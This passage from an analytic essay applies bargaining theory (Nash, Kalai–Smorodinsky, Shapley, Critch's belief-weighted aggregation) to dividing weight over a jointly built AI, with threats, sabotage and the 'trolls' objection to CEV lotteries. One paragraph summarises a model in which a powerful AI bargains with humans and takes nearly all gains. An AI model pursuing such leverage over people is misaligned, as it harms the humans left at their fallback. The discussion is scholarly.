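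In the running example, the implied weights are surprisingly uninformative. Builder and Blocker both gain 25 units, so their weights are equal. The 80–20 division also implies equal weights, since 0.8/40 = 0.2/10. With equal weights, every division of the 100 units is tied, so Builder's advantage comes entirely from which division the parties choose. A promise to give Blocker equal weight would therefore be worth nothing to it without a rule for breaking ties.

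**A curved example.** Now let each party's utility be the square root of its share of the resources, so that extra resources matter less to a party the more it already has. The first party's fallback is 0.6, which is what it would get from 36% of the resources, and the second party's is 0. If x is the first party's share, the Nash solution maximizes

(√x − 0.6) × √(1 − x).

The maximum is at √x ≈ 0.873, so x is about 0.76. The first party gains about 0.273 in utility and the second about 0.488. The weights are the inverses of these gains, scaled to add up to 1, which gives about 0.64 and 0.36. The party with the better fallback gets 76% of the resources and 64% of the weight, despite gaining less utility from the agreement.

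Other rules give different answers on the same frontier:

| Rule | First party's resources | First party's implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 74% | 62% |
| Nash | 76% | 64% |
| Equal gains in utility | 88% | 73% |

Equal weights would also leave both parties better off than no agreement. The first party's utility would be about 0.71, compared with 0.6 without an agreement, so the need to secure its participation doesn't by itself justify a weight of 64%. That need would rule out equal weights only if the first party could get the equivalent of more than half the resources alone. The last rule, which requires equal gains, gives the most to the party with the better fallback, even though it sounds the most egalitarian. That party is already well supplied, so it needs a lot more resources to gain as much utility as the other.

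The implied weights are specific to one bargain. If the AI keeps the weights of 0.64 and 0.36 and later has to divide something that both parties value in proportion to the amount, it will give all of it to the first party. An AI that applied the Nash rule again would split the new gains, so the parties need to decide whether they are agreeing on fixed weights or on a bargaining rule.

A group that keeps applying the Nash rule doesn't behave like a single expected-utility maximizer, though. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) finds that neither the Nash solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's is consistent with rationality. If rationality requires satisfying the axioms of expected utility, the Nash rule fails in the earlier case of the agents who want paperclips and staples, because it would choose the coin toss over either certain result.

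### Two parties building one machine

Nash's theory assumes that the parties agree on what each option would lead to. Two nations building an AI together may disagree about that, as Alice and Bob disagree about the cake's tint. Critch shows that when the parties disagree, the weights must change with what the machine observes.

Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that no fixed pair of weights can match Alice and Bob's bet on the tint. Each expects 27 from the bet, compared with 20 from half a cake. With fixed weights, the robot could let the tint decide only if two options tied. If Alice's weight is exactly one third, halving the cake ties with giving Bob all of it, but Alice would still expect 20 at most. If her weight is exactly two thirds, halving the cake ties with giving her all of it, and Bob would expect 20 at most.

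The general theorem covers a machine that makes a series of observations and decisions. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w1 and w2, the machine always chooses the action that maximizes

w1 × P1 × E1[U1] + w2 × P2 × E2[U2].

Here P1 is the probability that the first party's original beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions, and E1[U1] is that party's expected utility according to its own beliefs. P2 and E2[U2] are the same for the second party. So the machine evaluates each party's interests using that party's beliefs, and gives more weight to the party whose beliefs better predicted the observations. If the parties share the same beliefs, the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

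One way to see why is to imagine a hidden coin toss. With probability w1, the world works as the first party thinks and only that party's utility counts; with probability w2, the same is true of the second. A policy is Pareto optimal for the two parties exactly when it is optimal for a single agent who faces this coin and can't see how it landed. As evidence comes in, that agent would use Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for how the coin landed, and these probabilities serve as the weights. The coin is only a mathematical device, so the parties don't have to think that good predictions reveal whose values are correct.

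This can quickly undo a bargained advantage. If two parties start with weights of 0.64 and 0.36, and the machine then observes something that the first party thought 10% likely and the second 90% likely, the weights become about 0.16 and 0.84. Both parties would accept the arrangement beforehand, because each expects to be the better predictor.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested a simple machine of this kind in a grid world with two goals. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of failing. When every move worked, the machine first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The second party had given eight successes in a row a probability of only about 17%, so the first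 party's relative weight had grown about sixfold.

In another run, moves could fail, and the first one did. The first party had given this no probability, so its weight fell to zero and the machine went to goal 2. Desai and colleagues also simulated what the losing party would expect at each stage. In the first run, the second party's expectations held up until the machine turned, then fell sharply. In the other, the first party could see right after the failed move that the machine would never reach that party's goal. Desai and colleagues note that a losing party may be tempted to end cooperation, because an agreement it expected to gain from when it signed may now be worth less to it than its fallback.

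The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should want to learn it before betting against him. Critch suggests that she might accept a lower weight in exchange for the information. Knowledge would then be another source of bargaining power, largely unrelated to how much either of them needs the cake.

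The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch lists several problems that a negotiation framework would still have to solve. One is that the weights may leave a party below its fallback. Another is that weights can't pick out a division where the frontier is flat. For this second problem, Critch suggests modifying the utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves, which loses a little utility. In the running example, the entire frontier is flat, so the form of that modification would decide who gets what.

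Critch also lists the problem that parties may exaggerate their fallbacks. Suppose Builder persuades Blocker that it could secure 60 units alone instead of 40. The apparent surplus shrinks to 30 units, and splitting it equally gives Builder 75 instead of 65. Each unit of exaggeration that is believed gains a party half a unit when there are two parties, and two thirds of a unit when there are three. But if both sides overstate their fallbacks so much that their claims total more than 100 units, they will see no room for a deal and may abandon one that would have benefited both. Fallbacks are especially hard to verify in AI, because they depend on how well a party's own secret or unfinished project would turn out.

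### Nash bargaining in recent work on AI

Researchers have begun to use bargaining rules when training AI on conflicting preferences. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) places Nash bargaining among methods that combine a group's utilities into one objective. It classes these as "non-game" methods and separates them from work on people who misreport their preferences to influence the model. A developer can therefore calculate a Nash bargain without anyone bargaining. This saves the effort of negotiating, but the people concerned may never have had a chance to refuse.

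A procedure in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies the implied weights to training language models with several objectives. At each training step, it calculates how changing the model would affect each objective, then looks for weights that make each objective's weight multiplied by its improvement close to 1, which is the inverse relation derived above. An objective that is improving slowly therefore gets more weight. The parties here are training objectives, not people, and the procedure measures improvement from the current model. If the objectives did stand for people or states, a powerful state and a powerless one would start from the same point, because the procedure wouldn't account for what each could get without the project.

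Other work uses AI to help parties reach a bargain. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) considers AI agents that propose a division for several stakeholders to accept or reject. Human negotiators fix on the first offer, worry too much about losses and often settle early, so a system that learned from their behaviour could copy these habits. The paper aims for the Nash solution instead, and argues that correcting a biased proposal afterwards is inadequate. This approach would help a party that negotiates badly, but not one with a poor fallback, since a poor fallback lowers a party's share under the Nash solution itself.

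The prompts in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) ask a language model to list everyone involved in a situation, identify possible actions, and simulate a negotiation between rational people seeking mutual benefit. The model must assume that all the stakeholders can take part, even if the story says that some are absent. In the running example, an instruction like this could bring Bystanders into the negotiation even though Builder and Blocker don't need them. Including them is a moral decision about whose consent should matter, and it is made before the simulated bargaining starts.

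The Nash formula needs numerical utilities, which people can't easily supply. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) studies a mediator who can learn only the direction in which each party would like to move from the current proposal. It proves that no algorithm with this information can find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in every standard bargaining problem. It also warns that these solutions can change if a neural network that stands in for a party distorts its utility scale, even when the network ranks the options correctly. In the divided-pie example, a network might represent the cautious agent's utility by its share of the pie instead of the square root of that share. It would still rank bigger pieces above smaller ones, but the Nash division would give that agent one half instead of one third. The paper proposes another bargaining rule that uses only directions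 and each party's distance from its preferred outcome.

The AI itself may also be a bargaining party. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models humans and an AI using the asymmetric Nash solution. As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, the agreement approaches the AI's favorite among the terms that leave the humans no worse off than their fallback. In the running example, a Builder with nearly all the bargaining power would take almost 90 units and leave Blocker little more than 10. If no terms are acceptable to both sides, the humans get only their fallback. The paper also covers AIs that compete to be the humans' partner, each willing to improve its offer until winning is no better for it than losing. Such competition can protect a party whose own bargaining power is too weak to protect it.

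## Threats and the choice of disagreement point

The 65–35 division in the running example is calculated from fallbacks of 40 and 10 units. Those are what Builder and Blocker would get if the talks failed and each developed its own system without interference. But Blocker might attack Builder's project, or a treaty might stop them both. The Nash solution takes the disagreement point as given, so somebody has to choose one before applying the formula.

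### Candidates for the disagreement point

One candidate for the disagreement point is the status quo. It is easy to identify, but it preserves the parties' existing advantages. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, discusses a well-known example in which Rich and Poor can have $1,000 if they agree on how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and threatens to walk away, and Poor, who needs the money, accepts. Neither gets any of the $1,000 without a deal, so their fallbacks look equal, but Rich can afford to lose it. The split may satisfy them equally if $100 means as much to Poor as $900 does to Rich, but Luban still expects most people to find it outrageous.

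Open conflict may be a better guess at the disagreement point when the parties are rivals. Suppose Blocker can sabotage Builder's project. The attack would cut Builder's fallback from 40 to 10 and Blocker's own from 10 to 5.

A third possibility is that nobody builds the AI, perhaps because of an enforceable ban. The units measure benefits from AI, so both fallbacks are then zero and Builder's lead gives it no bargaining advantage.

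Finally, gains could be measured from an imaginary lottery that picks one party to rule and use the AI as it likes. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) handles uncertain fallbacks by taking their expected value. If each person has one ticket, and Builder has 1 million people and Blocker 9 million, Builder has a 10% chance of getting all 100 units.

| If there is no agreement | Builder's fallback | Blocker's fallback | Nash division |
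|---|---|---|---|
| Separate projects | 40 | 10 | 65–35 |
| Sabotage | 10 | 5 | 52.5–47.5 |
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 50–50 |
| Lottery, one ticket per person | 10 | 90 | 10–90 |

The lottery leaves no surplus to bargain over, so its odds determine the division. If Bystanders also had tickets, the division would be 1, 9 and 90, the same as an equal division per person.

Separate projects, sabotage and a ban could all happen if talks failed. The lottery for control of Builder's AI is a proposal about where a fair negotiation should start, and nobody expects Builder to actually hold one. A Builder that can get 40 units alone has to be persuaded or forced to accept that starting point.

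### Nash's game of threats

Nash's original theory left out sabotage and other threats. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended it to cover them. Each party first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. Once both know these threats, each demands a payoff. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, they carry out their threats.

Many pairs of demands would be stable, so Nash needed a reason to expect the pair that maximizes the product of gains. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) formalizes a suggestion Nash made about this but didn't pursue.

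When Builder and Blocker divide 100 units, the Nash solution gives Builder

(100 + dB − dK)/2,

where dB and dK are the two fallbacks. Only the gap between them matters. Builder wants to widen it and Blocker wants to narrow it, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game even though both sides gain from an agreement. *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020), which applies the theory to vehicles that pay for right of way, calculates the threats in this way.

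Sabotage narrows the gap from 30 units to 5, so Builder's share falls from 65 to 52.5 and Blocker's rises from 35 to 47.5. Blocker gains 12.5 units by threatening an action that would leave it 5 units worse off. The project still yields 100 units, and Blocker contributes no more to it than before. In general, a party gains from making a threat if carrying it out would hurt the other party more, and the gain is half the difference between the two losses.

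The threat also makes the agreement look more beneficial, because each party now gains 42.5 units over its fallback instead of 25. Anyone who judged agreements by how much both sides gain would prefer the one Blocker obtained by threatening sabotage.

Suppose Builder could also threaten to retaliate, which would lower its own fallback by 3 units and Blocker's by 5. The fallbacks become 7 and 0, and the division moves to 53.5 and 46.5, so Builder recovers one unit. But if talks failed, the two would now have 7 units between them, compared with 50 if they had parted without harming each other.

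*Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) describes Kohlberg and Neyman's extension to any number of players, in which a group's threat power is how far it can push its own total payoff above everyone else's, whatever the others do. A player who cannot affect anybody's payoff, like Bystanders in the running example, gets nothing. In a theory like this, the power to harm raises a player's share just as the power to help does, so a player who can only do damage still gets something. Suppose Builder could produce all 100 units alone, and Blocker could contribute nothing but could destroy 60 of them at no cost to itself. Builder would get 70 units and Blocker 30.

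Blocker would lose 5 units and gain nothing by carrying out its threat of sabotage after talks had failed. Nash's game assumes that the parties are bound by their threats anyway. Abreu and Pearce find enforcement much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can make contracts. Two states negotiating once over a superintelligence may not meet those conditions. If Builder doesn't believe the threat, the fallbacks remain 40 and 10.

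On the other hand, Blocker might sabotage the project to protect itself, whether or not anyone was bargaining. Builder would then have to account for the risk even if nobody had made a threat.

People do make such threats when they can. Luban describes research by Steven Pepe, who gave hundreds of lawyers a negotiation problem in which one side learns that the other side's clients are illegal immigrants. Many of the lawyers used the threat of deportation to get a better settlement, which Luban considers very close to extortion.

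### Braithwaite's musicians

Braithwaite's (1955) *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* gives the classic example of an advantage that comes purely from the disagreement point. In it, one of two neighbours, Luke and Matthew, plays jazz trumpet and the other plays classical piano. According to The Spectator's (1955) review, they have the same free hour each day and can hear anything in the building louder than conversation. They need a fair way to divide the playing time.

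The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives these utilities for the four possibilities:

| Who plays | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1/9 |

Each man would most like to play alone. Luke's worst outcome is both of them playing at once, while Matthew's is silence. Braithwaite took both playing as the fallback, which gives Matthew the advantage because he minds it less. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* report that in the resulting Nash division Luke plays 1/14 of the time and Matthew 13/14. If the fallback were silence, the same formula would give Luke 13/42, or about 31%.

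Luke would prefer silence as the fallback, but he can't bring it about alone. The next table shows Luke's share of the playing time under the Nash solution, depending on what each man would do without an agreement.

| | Matthew would be silent | Matthew would play |
|---|---|---|
| Luke would be silent | 31% | 0% |
| Luke would play | 100% | 7% |

Each man does better by threatening to play, whatever the other threatens. So Luke has to threaten the outcome he hates most, and he still ends up with only 7%. Matthew's advantage doesn't depend on how much either man loves music. In a negotiation over AI, a government that cared little about its people's suffering in a war would have the same advantage over one that cared a lot.

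Braithwaite built on a method of Howard Raiffa's, as Suppes (1958) explains in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, and didn't use the Nash solution. The method first solves a zero-sum game in which the payoff for each outcome is Luke's advantage or disadvantage relative to Matthew. It then makes both men as well off as possible without changing that relative advantage. This requires a common unit of utility, which Braithwaite derived from the geometry of a parabola. Suppes doubted that the musicians would find the geometry a good reason to accept an arbitrator's advice.

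If we treat the utilities in the table as comparable, requiring equal gains gives Luke 7/23 of the time, or about 30%. The choice of rule therefore matters about as much as the choice between noise and silence as the disagreement point, though Matthew still gets more than twice as much time as Luke.

Barry (1979), in *Don't Shoot The Trumpeter*, objects that Braithwaite and others try to distribute utility when they should distribute opportunity. If we are dividing the opportunity to play, it is much less obvious why Matthew's tolerance for noise should earn him extra hours.

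### A lottery for who rules

A lottery appears to solve this problem, because nobody can improve their odds by threatening damage. Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, designed for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, imagines delegates for each theory negotiating over what to do. In his original proposal, the delegates measure their gains against a lottery in which each has a chance of becoming dictator. Arbital draws on this model to argue that a minority could protect animals under CEV.

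Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives a great deal of power to anyone who wants to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people are "trolls" who would, if they ruled, make the world as bad as possible for everybody else. They aren't bluffing to get a better deal; this is what they want. Everyone else values the best possible world at +1, a world with nothing in it for them at 0, and the trolls' world at −100. If any non-troll ruler would give the other non-trolls the full +1, the lottery is worth

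0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of them. They would rather let the trolls have all the resources, on condition that the trolls harm nobody, than face the lottery.

In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and says that trolls could "steal the entire future" this way. He considers this more than enough reason not to start from such a lottery. He adds that anyone, possibly including himself, who can't reliably spot the problem isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

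The example depends on how bad the trolls' world is. If it were worth −50 to everyone else instead of −100, the lottery would be worth 0.49 to them, so they would give up at most about half of what they could have had to avoid it. With 1% trolls, the lottery becomes worthless when the bad world is 99 times as bad as the best one is good. It doesn't seem far-fetched that a superintelligence designed to cause suffering could create a world that bad.

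Also, even if a negative fallback means people would accept a bad outcome, the bargain may give them a much better one. Suppose the trolls value harmless control of all the resources half as much as their ideal world. If everyone else shares one goal, and the Nash exponents match the two groups' populations, the trolls get only about 3% of the resources, compared with about half if the two groups bargain as equals.

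But most people don't share a single goal. If they mainly want resources for themselves, each expects almost nothing when somebody else rules, so each values the lottery at about −1. Avoiding the trolls' world then accounts for nearly all of each person's gain from a deal, however small their share of the resources. Even with exponents based on population, a large group of trolls with a common purpose could take almost everything. Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore closest to the truth when the other 99% are divided.

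The same issue arises for a single person who is unsure about ethics. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat this person's decision as a bargain between the moral theories the person finds plausible. A natural disagreement point is again a lottery, in which each theory's chance of determining the decision equals the person's confidence in it. They find the bargaining approach somewhat less prone than maximizing expected moral value to "fanaticism", in which a very improbable theory determines a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true.

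Cederborg's objection still applies to the bargaining approach. A theory can't gain an advantage in a Nash bargain just by scaling up its own utilities, but if its top-ranked option would be a catastrophe according to a rival theory, including that option in the lottery lowers the rival's fallback. A theory with 1% credence could then extract large concessions in exchange for ruling that option out. How often this happens depends on how often one plausible moral theory recommends what is a catastrophe according to another, and few plausible theories are as opposed to each other as the trolls are to everyone else.

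In their working paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximizing expected moral value, for other reasons. The 2024 version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* leaves open which approach is better.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to their credence in it. If the trolls can do damage in proportion to their resources, giving them 1% of the resources is no better than giving them a 1% chance of controlling everything. Their 1% causes 1 unit of harm and the rest produces 0.99 units of good, so the total is −0.01, as before. Dividing the resources helps only if small amounts do disproportionately little damage, or if a rule prevents people from using their share to hurt others.

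### Disagreement points that exclude threats

The most direct response to threats is to leave them out of the disagreement point. Gauthier's theory of justice does this by excluding gains made at others' expense, and John Rawls denied that threat advantage could be a basis for political justice. In the running example, the parties would ignore Blocker's ability to sabotage and return to fallbacks of 40 and 10. Blocker would get 35 units, far more than the 5 it would have after an attack, so it has good reason to accept, provided it believes Builder won't offer more.

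To apply this remedy, the parties have to agree on what counts as a threat. A company that refuses to sell chips leaves the buyer worse off than a sale would, but it is usually entitled to refuse. Sabotage seems a clearer case, but the saboteur can describe it as self-defence against a rival's bid for dominance, as Hendrycks and Khoja do. Luban argues that judging fairness from within a negotiation is circular, because which tactics are fair depends partly on which outcomes are fair, and vice versa. He thinks the circularity need not be vicious, but a theory that excludes unfair threats still needs some source for its idea of fairness.

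Using equal division as the disagreement point avoids the need to classify threats, because nobody can lower someone else's starting share by threatening them. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, discusses Rawls's use of equal division as a benchmark for measuring mutual advantage. But starting from equality already settles much of what Builder and Blocker are arguing about, and Builder may not accept that starting point.

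A less demanding approach treats a threat as a limit on acceptable agreements without subtracting it from anyone's payoff. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a version of the Nash solution that treats threats by coalitions this way. If the same idea is applied to individual fallbacks and gains are measured from zero, the result is again the equal split in which a fallback only guarantees its owner a minimum. Sabotage that cuts Builder's fallback from 40 to 10 then changes nothing, because Builder's 50 units were already above the minimum. But if Builder could secure more than 50 alone, Blocker could still gain by threatening to reduce that figure.

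None of this deals with trolls unless the rules also limit what trolls may do with power. A rule against strategic threats doesn't apply to people who sincerely want to cause harm. Cederborg has suggested giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that concern that person. That would let potential victims resist the trolls' wishes, but someone would have to decide which preferences concern whom. A parent's wishes for a child and a believer's wishes for the whole community would be difficult cases.

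### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Builder could also make the threat unprofitable. In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed that a party should sometimes refuse an offer it considers unfair, just often enough that the other side does no better by making it. Suppose Builder considers 65–35 fair, but Blocker demands 47.5 units and will carry out the sabotage if refused. If Builder refuses 30% of the time, Blocker can expect

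0.7 × 47.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 34.75.

This is slightly less than the 35 units it could have had by asking for a fair share. If Blocker asked for 36, Builder would need to refuse only a little over 3% of the time. Small, honest disagreements about fairness would therefore rarely cause a breakdown, which is the advantage over refusing every unfair offer.

The policy works only if Blocker knows about it and believes it before making a demand. Blocker also has to care about its expected payoff, and both sides need reasonable estimates of what a breakdown would bring. If Blocker has already committed to demanding 47.5 units, Builder's policy creates a 30% chance of sabotage and reduces Builder's expected payoff to 39.75 units, compared with 52.5 if it gave in. The policy's benefit comes from discouraging future demands, so it helps little if there is only one negotiation and its failure can't be undone.

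### Safe Pareto improvements

Another remedy is to reduce the damage from carrying out threats, even if threats still occur. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) studied *safe Pareto improvements*, which change how parties will act in a conflict and are certain to leave everyone at least as well off as without the change. For example, two countries could agree to replace a war over territory with a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would have.

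Builder and Blocker could agree that if talks fail, they will get 50 and 45 units instead of 10 and 5. A breakdown would then waste 5 of the 100 units instead of 85. But Builder would still get 5 units more than Blocker if talks failed, so the Nash solution would still give them 52.5 and 47.5, and Blocker would keep its gain from the threat.

Both parties must be able to trust the substitute. An AI that can inspect another AI's code may be able to verify such a commitment, though the same transparency could make aggressive threats more credible. The parties must also bargain as they did before. If the milder consequences encourage Blocker to demand more, or make a breakdown more likely, Builder could end up worse off than under the original arrangement.

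A related idea is to give an AI a surrogate goal, meaning something harmless that it treats as if it mattered. If the AI responds to threats against the surrogate just as it would to threats against people, an extortionist may threaten the surrogate instead, and carrying out the threat would then hurt nobody. This can work against an extortionist who only wants concessions, but not against Cederborg's trolls, who want real people to suffer.

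## Contribution as a claim to extra weight

Blocker raised its share from 35 units to 47.5 by threatening sabotage, without contributing more to the project. Someone who dislikes that result might prefer to reward parties for what they contribute, which often doesn't match their power. People whose books and forum posts have already trained a model can't remove them, so they may have contributed a lot and have nothing left to bargain with. An official who can refuse a permit for a data centre has plenty of power but may have contributed nothing.

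The case for rewarding contributors can rest on desert, ownership or incentives. None of these automatically supports giving them a greater say over the AI's values, because they could be given money instead. Money and a greater say are similar rewards when an AI divides up resources and lets each party use its share freely, since a bigger share then brings more control over the future. They differ on questions that need one answer for everybody, such as whether an AI may deceive people for their own good.

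### Desert

A desert claim has three parts, as Evan Behrle explains in *Desert and Economic Interdependence*: a person, something they deserve, and a basis for deserving it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two common bases, effort and performance, and says performance can include what someone contributed to a group. These two bases can favour different people. For example, an engineer might spend years on an approach that fails, while a colleague contributes more through a lucky idea that took little effort.

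Either basis might justify higher pay or public credit, but it is harder to see why either would justify more say over values. A talent for designing chips doesn't make someone's view of how other people should live more important than a nurse's. A contributor who worked on safety may have shown unusually good judgment, which would be a reason to listen to them. But good judgment would be an equally strong reason to listen to an outsider who had contributed nothing.

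### Ownership

Owners normally decide what to do with their property, so the claim that makers own what they make leads more directly to control. But it doesn't reliably give control to the people who contributed most. Engineers usually sell their work to an employer for wages and shares. The company then owns the system, and somebody who bought its stock last week has a better claim than an engineer who has sold their shares.

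Some defenders of property don't want to reward contribution at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes the objection that imposing a pattern on who has what conflicts with liberty or self-ownership. Rewarding everyone in proportion to their contribution would impose such a pattern. A libertarian would ask instead whether people acquired and exchanged their property fairly, which would be hard to answer for a company that trained its model on other people's writing without asking them.

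Ownership also has limits. Someone who builds a road may be entitled to charge a toll, but not to make laws for the towns along it. The more an AI's decisions govern people outside the project, the more its owner's claim to extra weight looks like a claim to rule them.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers the claim that whoever pays for the AI deserves to own the outcome. Bostrom expects people to use this claim to rationalize a power grab, and calls it "probably false". He argues that the project would impose a vast risk on everyone else and so owe them compensation, which could only be a stake in the benefits.

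This reply doesn't deny that the sponsor has earned something. It sets a debt against the sponsor's claim, so its force depends on how large the risk was. In a note, Bostrom allows that people who help to bring about a safe and beneficial superintelligence might merit a special reward, though nothing close to exclusive control. Extra weight might not be necessary for this. If people's extrapolated wishes included rewarding those who had worked hard for humanity, CEV could do so while still counting everyone equally. The beneficiaries of the project would then set the reward, and the contributors wouldn't be setting their own. (Bostrom has since analysed a model in which people around the world buy shares in a company developing AGI.)

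### Incentives

The incentive argument justifies a reward by what it will achieve. If skilled people and investors work harder for a promised reward, and everyone benefits from their work, the promise may be worth making even if nobody deserves the reward. *Superintelligence* calls such a promise "incentive wrapping" when it forms part of the AI's goal, which might give contributors extra resources or extra weight in the extrapolation. Bostrom describes this as a trade in which the project becomes more likely to succeed, but its goal is no longer quite the original one.

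This argument supports only as much reward as the work requires. Suppose joining the project takes Builder 5 more units of effort than its solo project would. A little over 45 units would then be enough to bring in Builder, and a little over 10 would be enough for Blocker. Neither party has a claim to the remaining units, nearly 45, under the incentive argument. Bostrom likewise thinks an ethical project should set aside at most a modest part of the benefits, and compares a project that sets aside more to a charity that spends 90% of its income on fundraisers' bonuses and advertising.

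The incentive argument also applies only to future work. No reward can encourage work that somebody has already finished, although breaking a promise to them would make the next promise less believable. A badly designed reward can also encourage the wrong work. Giving extra weight to whoever finishes first, for example, encourages people to rush. Bostrom suggests rewarding contributors for how much they raised the chance, as judged beforehand, that the project would succeed in the way its sponsors intended. Only a superintelligence could apply such a rule with much accuracy, so contributors would have to trust its assessment.

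Money will usually be enough of an incentive, except for people like the investor with plans for the galaxies. The argument does support giving such people a greater say, provided that the project needs them and can't find somebody less demanding.

### The Shapley value

The desert argument needs a way to measure contributions. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. Let v(S) be the benefit that a group S could secure without anyone else. The value of party i among n parties is

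φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of parties in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the probability that exactly those parties arrive before i if everyone joins in a random order.

It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists in an application to training data:

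1. Efficiency: the parties' values add up to the whole benefit.
2. Symmetry: two parties that add the same amount to every group get the same value.
3. Dummy player: a party that never adds anything gets nothing.
4. Additivity: a party's value in two tasks taken together is the sum of its values in each.

For Builder, Blocker and Bystanders there are six possible orders. Since Bystanders never add anything, only the order of the other two matters.

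| Order of joining | Builder adds | Blocker adds | Bystanders add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder before Blocker (3 orders) | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Blocker before Builder (3 orders) | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 65 | 35 | 0 |

The Nash solution gives the same numbers. When only two parties matter and can divide the benefit freely, both rules give each party what it could secure alone plus half of the surplus. Switching from bargaining power to contribution in this case therefore changes the justification but not the division.

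The first and third axioms exclude Bystanders before any calculation, because they require the whole benefit to go to the parties and forbid giving any of it to those who add nothing. That may be reasonable for dividing a firm's profits among partners. But applying these axioms to a technology that will affect 100 million people assumes what a defender of contribution has to prove, which is that being affected gives nobody a claim.

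A Shapley value is also a share, so using 0.65 and 0.35 as weights would hand Builder all 100 units.

### How scarcity and threats change a contribution

A party's Shapley value can change even if the party does the same work. Suppose a second supplier appears that is identical to Blocker. The project needs only one of them, and the other can still secure 10 units alone, so the total rises to 110, but Blocker's value falls to about 18.

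| Situation | Builder | Blocker | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 65 | 35 | Bystanders: 0 |
| Bystanders gain a veto | 56.7 | 26.7 | Bystanders: 16.7 |
| A second supplier appears | 73.3 | 18.3 | Second supplier: 18.3 |
| Blocker splits into two firms, both essential | 56.7 | 43.3 in total | Bystanders: 0 |

Once Bystanders have a veto, the formula treats their consent as a contribution, exactly as it treats a shipment of chips.

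Still, the Shapley value responds less sharply to scarcity than bargaining can. Once there are two suppliers, Builder can play one off against the other, and the only division in the core leaves each supplier with 10 units. The Shapley value gives each 18.3 because it also counts the orders in which a supplier joins before its competitor. A supplier facing competition would therefore do better by appealing to its contribution than by negotiating.

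Threats can also inflate a party's measured contribution. If v reflects what each party could secure alone after sabotage, Blocker's Shapley value rises to 47.5, just as its Nash share did, because Blocker can do more damage. To prevent this, someone has to rule that v describes what each group could achieve without sabotage.

The last row of the table shows a similar problem with who counts as one party. A data supplier can split its data among subsidiaries whose combined value exceeds what the single firm had. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "shell company attack" and proves that it works on average if performance levels off in a particular way as more data of the same kind comes in. The paper's remedy is to calculate a value for each data point and add up the values within each firm, so that splitting a firm doesn't change the total. This works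 because data points are natural units. A company or a government has no obvious equivalent unit, since dividing it into employees, shares, patents or machines could give different totals.

### The dispute over market rewards

Behrle names four defenders of the idea that workers deserve pay in proportion to what they contribute: the philosophers David Miller and Thomas Mulligan and the economists John Bates Clark and Gregory Mankiw. Mulligan starts from the principle that people should get out of an enterprise what they put into it, and psychologists have found that this principle is very widely held. Markets seem to apply it. As the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere (2019) summarizes the argument, competitive firms keep hiring until one more worker would bring in only as much as that worker costs, so wages match what workers add.

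An older objection is that people don't control how much they can contribute. Knight, Hayek and Rawls all made some version of it. According to Lister's *Wages, Talents, and Egalitarianism*, Knight, Friedman and Hayek saw inheriting a talent as morally equivalent to inheriting capital. Defenders can answer that people may deserve rewards for using talents they never chose, as we usually assume when we give a prize to a gifted pianist.

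Joseph Heath's *On the Very Idea of a Just Wage* (2018) objects to the whole project of reading desert into wages. In Heath's account, wages exist to channel labour to its best use, as prices do for any other resource. A worker's wage depends partly on how many others have the same skill. Heath has since complained that the moral reading of marginal productivity keeps coming back however often people refute it.

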